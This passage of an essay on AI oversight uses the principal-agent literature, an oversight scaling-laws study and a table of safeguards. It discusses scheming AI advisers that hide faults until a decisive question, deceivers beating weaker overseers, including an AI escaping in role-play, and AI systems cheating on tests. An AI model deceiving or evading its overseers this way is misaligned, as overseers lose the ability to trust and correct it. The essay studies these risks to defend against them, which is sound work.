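### Whether cleverer advisers do more harm

The argument assumes that a wider knowledge gap makes an adviser more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that the large literature on principals and agents has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, all else being equal. The agents in its models are usually perfectly rational, yet they do only modest harm. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom, and argues that it is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable managers.

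Coleman's rule for trust shows when Hanson would be right. Suppose a regent would gain the king £100 if honest and lose him £100 if hostile. The king should trust him if the chance that he is honest is above 50%. A regent ten times as capable might gain or lose the king £1,000, but the threshold would still be 50%. Now suppose the more capable regent could also hide his theft for longer, so that he would cost the king £2,000 if hostile. The king would then need to be more than 67% sure that he was honest.

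Hanson's own list of what makes agents troublesome includes hidden information, hidden actions, noisy evidence about results, and easy coordination among agents. When the gap in knowledge between an adviser and the person it advises widens, more information is hidden, so other things are not equal. His point still applies to a more capable adviser whose work people can check as well as before.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied that most of the models say little about the feared situation because they assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. In such a model, the twelve-year-old would know every trick open to the regent and could refuse to hire him. After a long search and conversations with economists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. (One reader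 pointed out that they had not described how they searched.)

They also found that the models' conclusions often depend on small details, so a result about one kind of job may not apply to another. Most models assume that courts will enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong had raised a related objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, arguing that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

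Hanson answered in the discussion that ordinary principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. He argued that if models that leave this out missed much of real life, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. He thinks anyone who claims that AI is radically different has to show why. One of his opponents accepted that the most extreme scenarios assume an unusual degree of unawareness, which counts against them, but thought a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would naturally produce it.

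Carlier and Davidson argue persuasively that the literature can't rule out the danger, since it has hardly studied principals who don't know what their agents can do. But a lack of models isn't evidence that the danger is real. Carlier and Davidson suggest that kings killed by their protectors may be a closer parallel than most of the economics literature. More recently, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economic theory already has concepts for some forms of AI scheming, which may help fill the gap.

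Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of the gap directly. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat one or more deceivers. Each model got one rating as an overseer, O, and another as a deceiver, D, for each game. As in chess, these ratings give the overseer's chance of winning:

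1 / (1 + 10^((D − O)/400)).

Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how both ratings changed with a model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking based on people's preferences. They used these lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success against a deceiver 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
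| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a debate judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimates also allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next if it passes. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance of success each would have only a 51% chance of success overall.

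The fitted lines partly support Hanson. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better deceivers. A weak overseer would therefore do about as badly against a moderately capable deceiver as against a very capable one. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the deceiver more than the overseer, but this was because stronger models more often wrote a harmful function that worked, not because they hid it better.

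These percentages are poor forecasts of how people will fare against a future system, because the overseers were AI models from 2025 or earlier, the deceivers were following instructions to deceive, and many of the hidden functions would have been obvious to a human programmer. The more useful finding is that the effect of a knowledge gap differs greatly between tasks, so developers can look for tasks in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the deceiver.

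### Learning from earlier failures

Mistakes in most research are recoverable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Carlsmith makes a similar point about building more capable AI, where a failed training run wastes time and money but the developer can try again. But if a flawed safety assessment leads to the release of a dangerous system, the developer may not get another chance.

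The risk also accumulates when each generation of AI helps to assess the next. Suppose each new system has a 5% chance of being dangerous and passing its assessment anyway. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous system passes over ten generations is about 40%.

People can learn more beforehand if less capable systems fail in similar ways. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, so he thought most work on the problem should wait. Developers now have such signs, including AI systems cheating on tests and the break-in at Hugging Face. These signs support his prediction but remove much of his reason for waiting.

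Developers can study visible failures, such as a model cheating on an impossible task, but what they learn applies mostly to systems that fail visibly. If a hostile system gave good advice until the decisive question, developers would have no failures to study and might take that as a sign that their methods were working.

### Deceit and honest error

An honest adviser can cause the same disaster if nobody notices its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such mistakes may be harder to find in AI research than in human research. One reason is that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. AI systems can also make mistakes that a human wouldn't think to look for. An AI system doing research might, for example, put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. An honest adviser will at least help to find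 its errors if it can, rather than hide them as a hostile one would.

Even correct research can lead to a false conclusion if its results depend on the same assumption, just as many experts can be wrong together if one company has paid them all. Suppose a system passes ten tests, each reported in a different paper, and that a safe system always passes each test while a scheming system passes it half the time. Someone who started with a 50% estimate that the system is scheming should lower it to about 0.1% if the tests are independent, but only to about 9% if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same mistaken theory and any system would pass them.

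Some safeguards therefore protect people from deceit but not from honest error, or the reverse.

| Safeguard | Against a deceitful adviser | Against an honest adviser's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the adviser's aims | Helps if the adviser can't fake it | Little help |
| Asking the adviser where it may be wrong | Little help | Helps with errors it can recognise |
| A second AI system as critic | Fails if both systems share the aim | Fails if both systems share the mistake |
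| Tests the adviser can't see or predict | Help with whatever they measure | Help with whatever they measure |
| Formal proof | Works if people choose the right statement | Works if people choose the right statement |
| Small steps that people can reverse | Limit the loss | Limit the loss |

Hidden tests, formal proofs and small, reversible steps work against both deliberate deception and honest mistakes because they don't depend on why the advice is wrong. A critic can also help with both if it doesn't share the adviser's aims or blind spots. A different company's model might be less likely to share them than another copy of the adviser, but models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

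Carlsmith illustrates the value of knowing an adviser's aims with the example of an employee who writes code. A manager's checks may catch innocent mistakes but miss faults that the employee has hidden on purpose. If the manager has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything, those checks may be enough. For AI systems, such evidence might come from studying how they behave in many situations or from tools that reveal what they are trying to do. A scheming system could distort the evidence from its behavior, and a sufficiently capable one might distort the evidence from the tools.

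Developers can test some of these safeguards before they have to rely on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that experts can already answer, to see whether a method of checking leads the non-experts to the right conclusion. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This could show which kinds of error people miss, but only among the kinds the first team thought to include.
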